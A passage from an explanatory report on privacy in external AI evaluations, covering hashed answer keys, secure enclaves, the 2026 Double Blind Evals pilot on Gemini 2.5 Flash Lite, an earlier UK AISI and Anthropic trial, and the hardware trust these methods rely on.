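Mistakes in the hashed answer key are hard to challenge because an outsider who suspects one can confirm that their own answer doesn't match but can't see what the experts wrote. Agreement among the experts should remove many individual mistakes, but not one they all share. A model can give the right chemical and still get no credit if its spelling differs from the key's, because the two spellings produce different hashes. Publishing the key also doesn't prevent a developer from misreporting its model's score.

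### Tests in which neither side sees the other's data

An evaluator running a private test normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and might later train on them, perhaps by accident. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model, but developers rarely provide one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 paper, observed that many proposals for private testing protected the developer's model but let the developer see the test.

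One way round this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave, which an outsider can check before sending any data.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on private prompts. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, supplied one set. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

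The procedure has five main steps:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both check the signed hash to confirm that it is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the scoring code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
4. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and scores the answers.
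5. The evaluator receives overall results, and the operator shuts the enclave down.

Either side may want to hide part of its code as well as its data. The system allows this if the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

In a much more limited trial in 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that the evaluators could see the model's architecture. The 2026 pilot, by contrast, protected a model and prompts that their owners wanted to keep private.

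#### Trust in the hardware

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's protection, so users still need to trust that they won't. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users also have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware against physical attacks.

In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the company that owned the model also controlled the building and the machines. The evaluators therefore depended more on the chip makers than they would have with an independent cloud provider. This still protects the prompts better than sending them to Google in readable form and relying on a promise not to keep them.

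The evaluator still holds the dangerous prompts and any answer key, and the model has to read the prompts inside the enclave, but the developer's staff don't receive them. An overall score also reveals much less than a hashed key, which confirms or rejects each answer separately. The evaluator can use open-ended questions because its scoring code doesn't need an exact match.

If the developer thinks the score is wrong, it has little evidence for challenging it. Before the test, it can object to the parts of the scoring code it can see, but it can't point to a badly worded prompt or a mistake in an answer key it has never read. The evaluator can recheck its own material or show it to someone both sides trust, who would also have to keep it secret.
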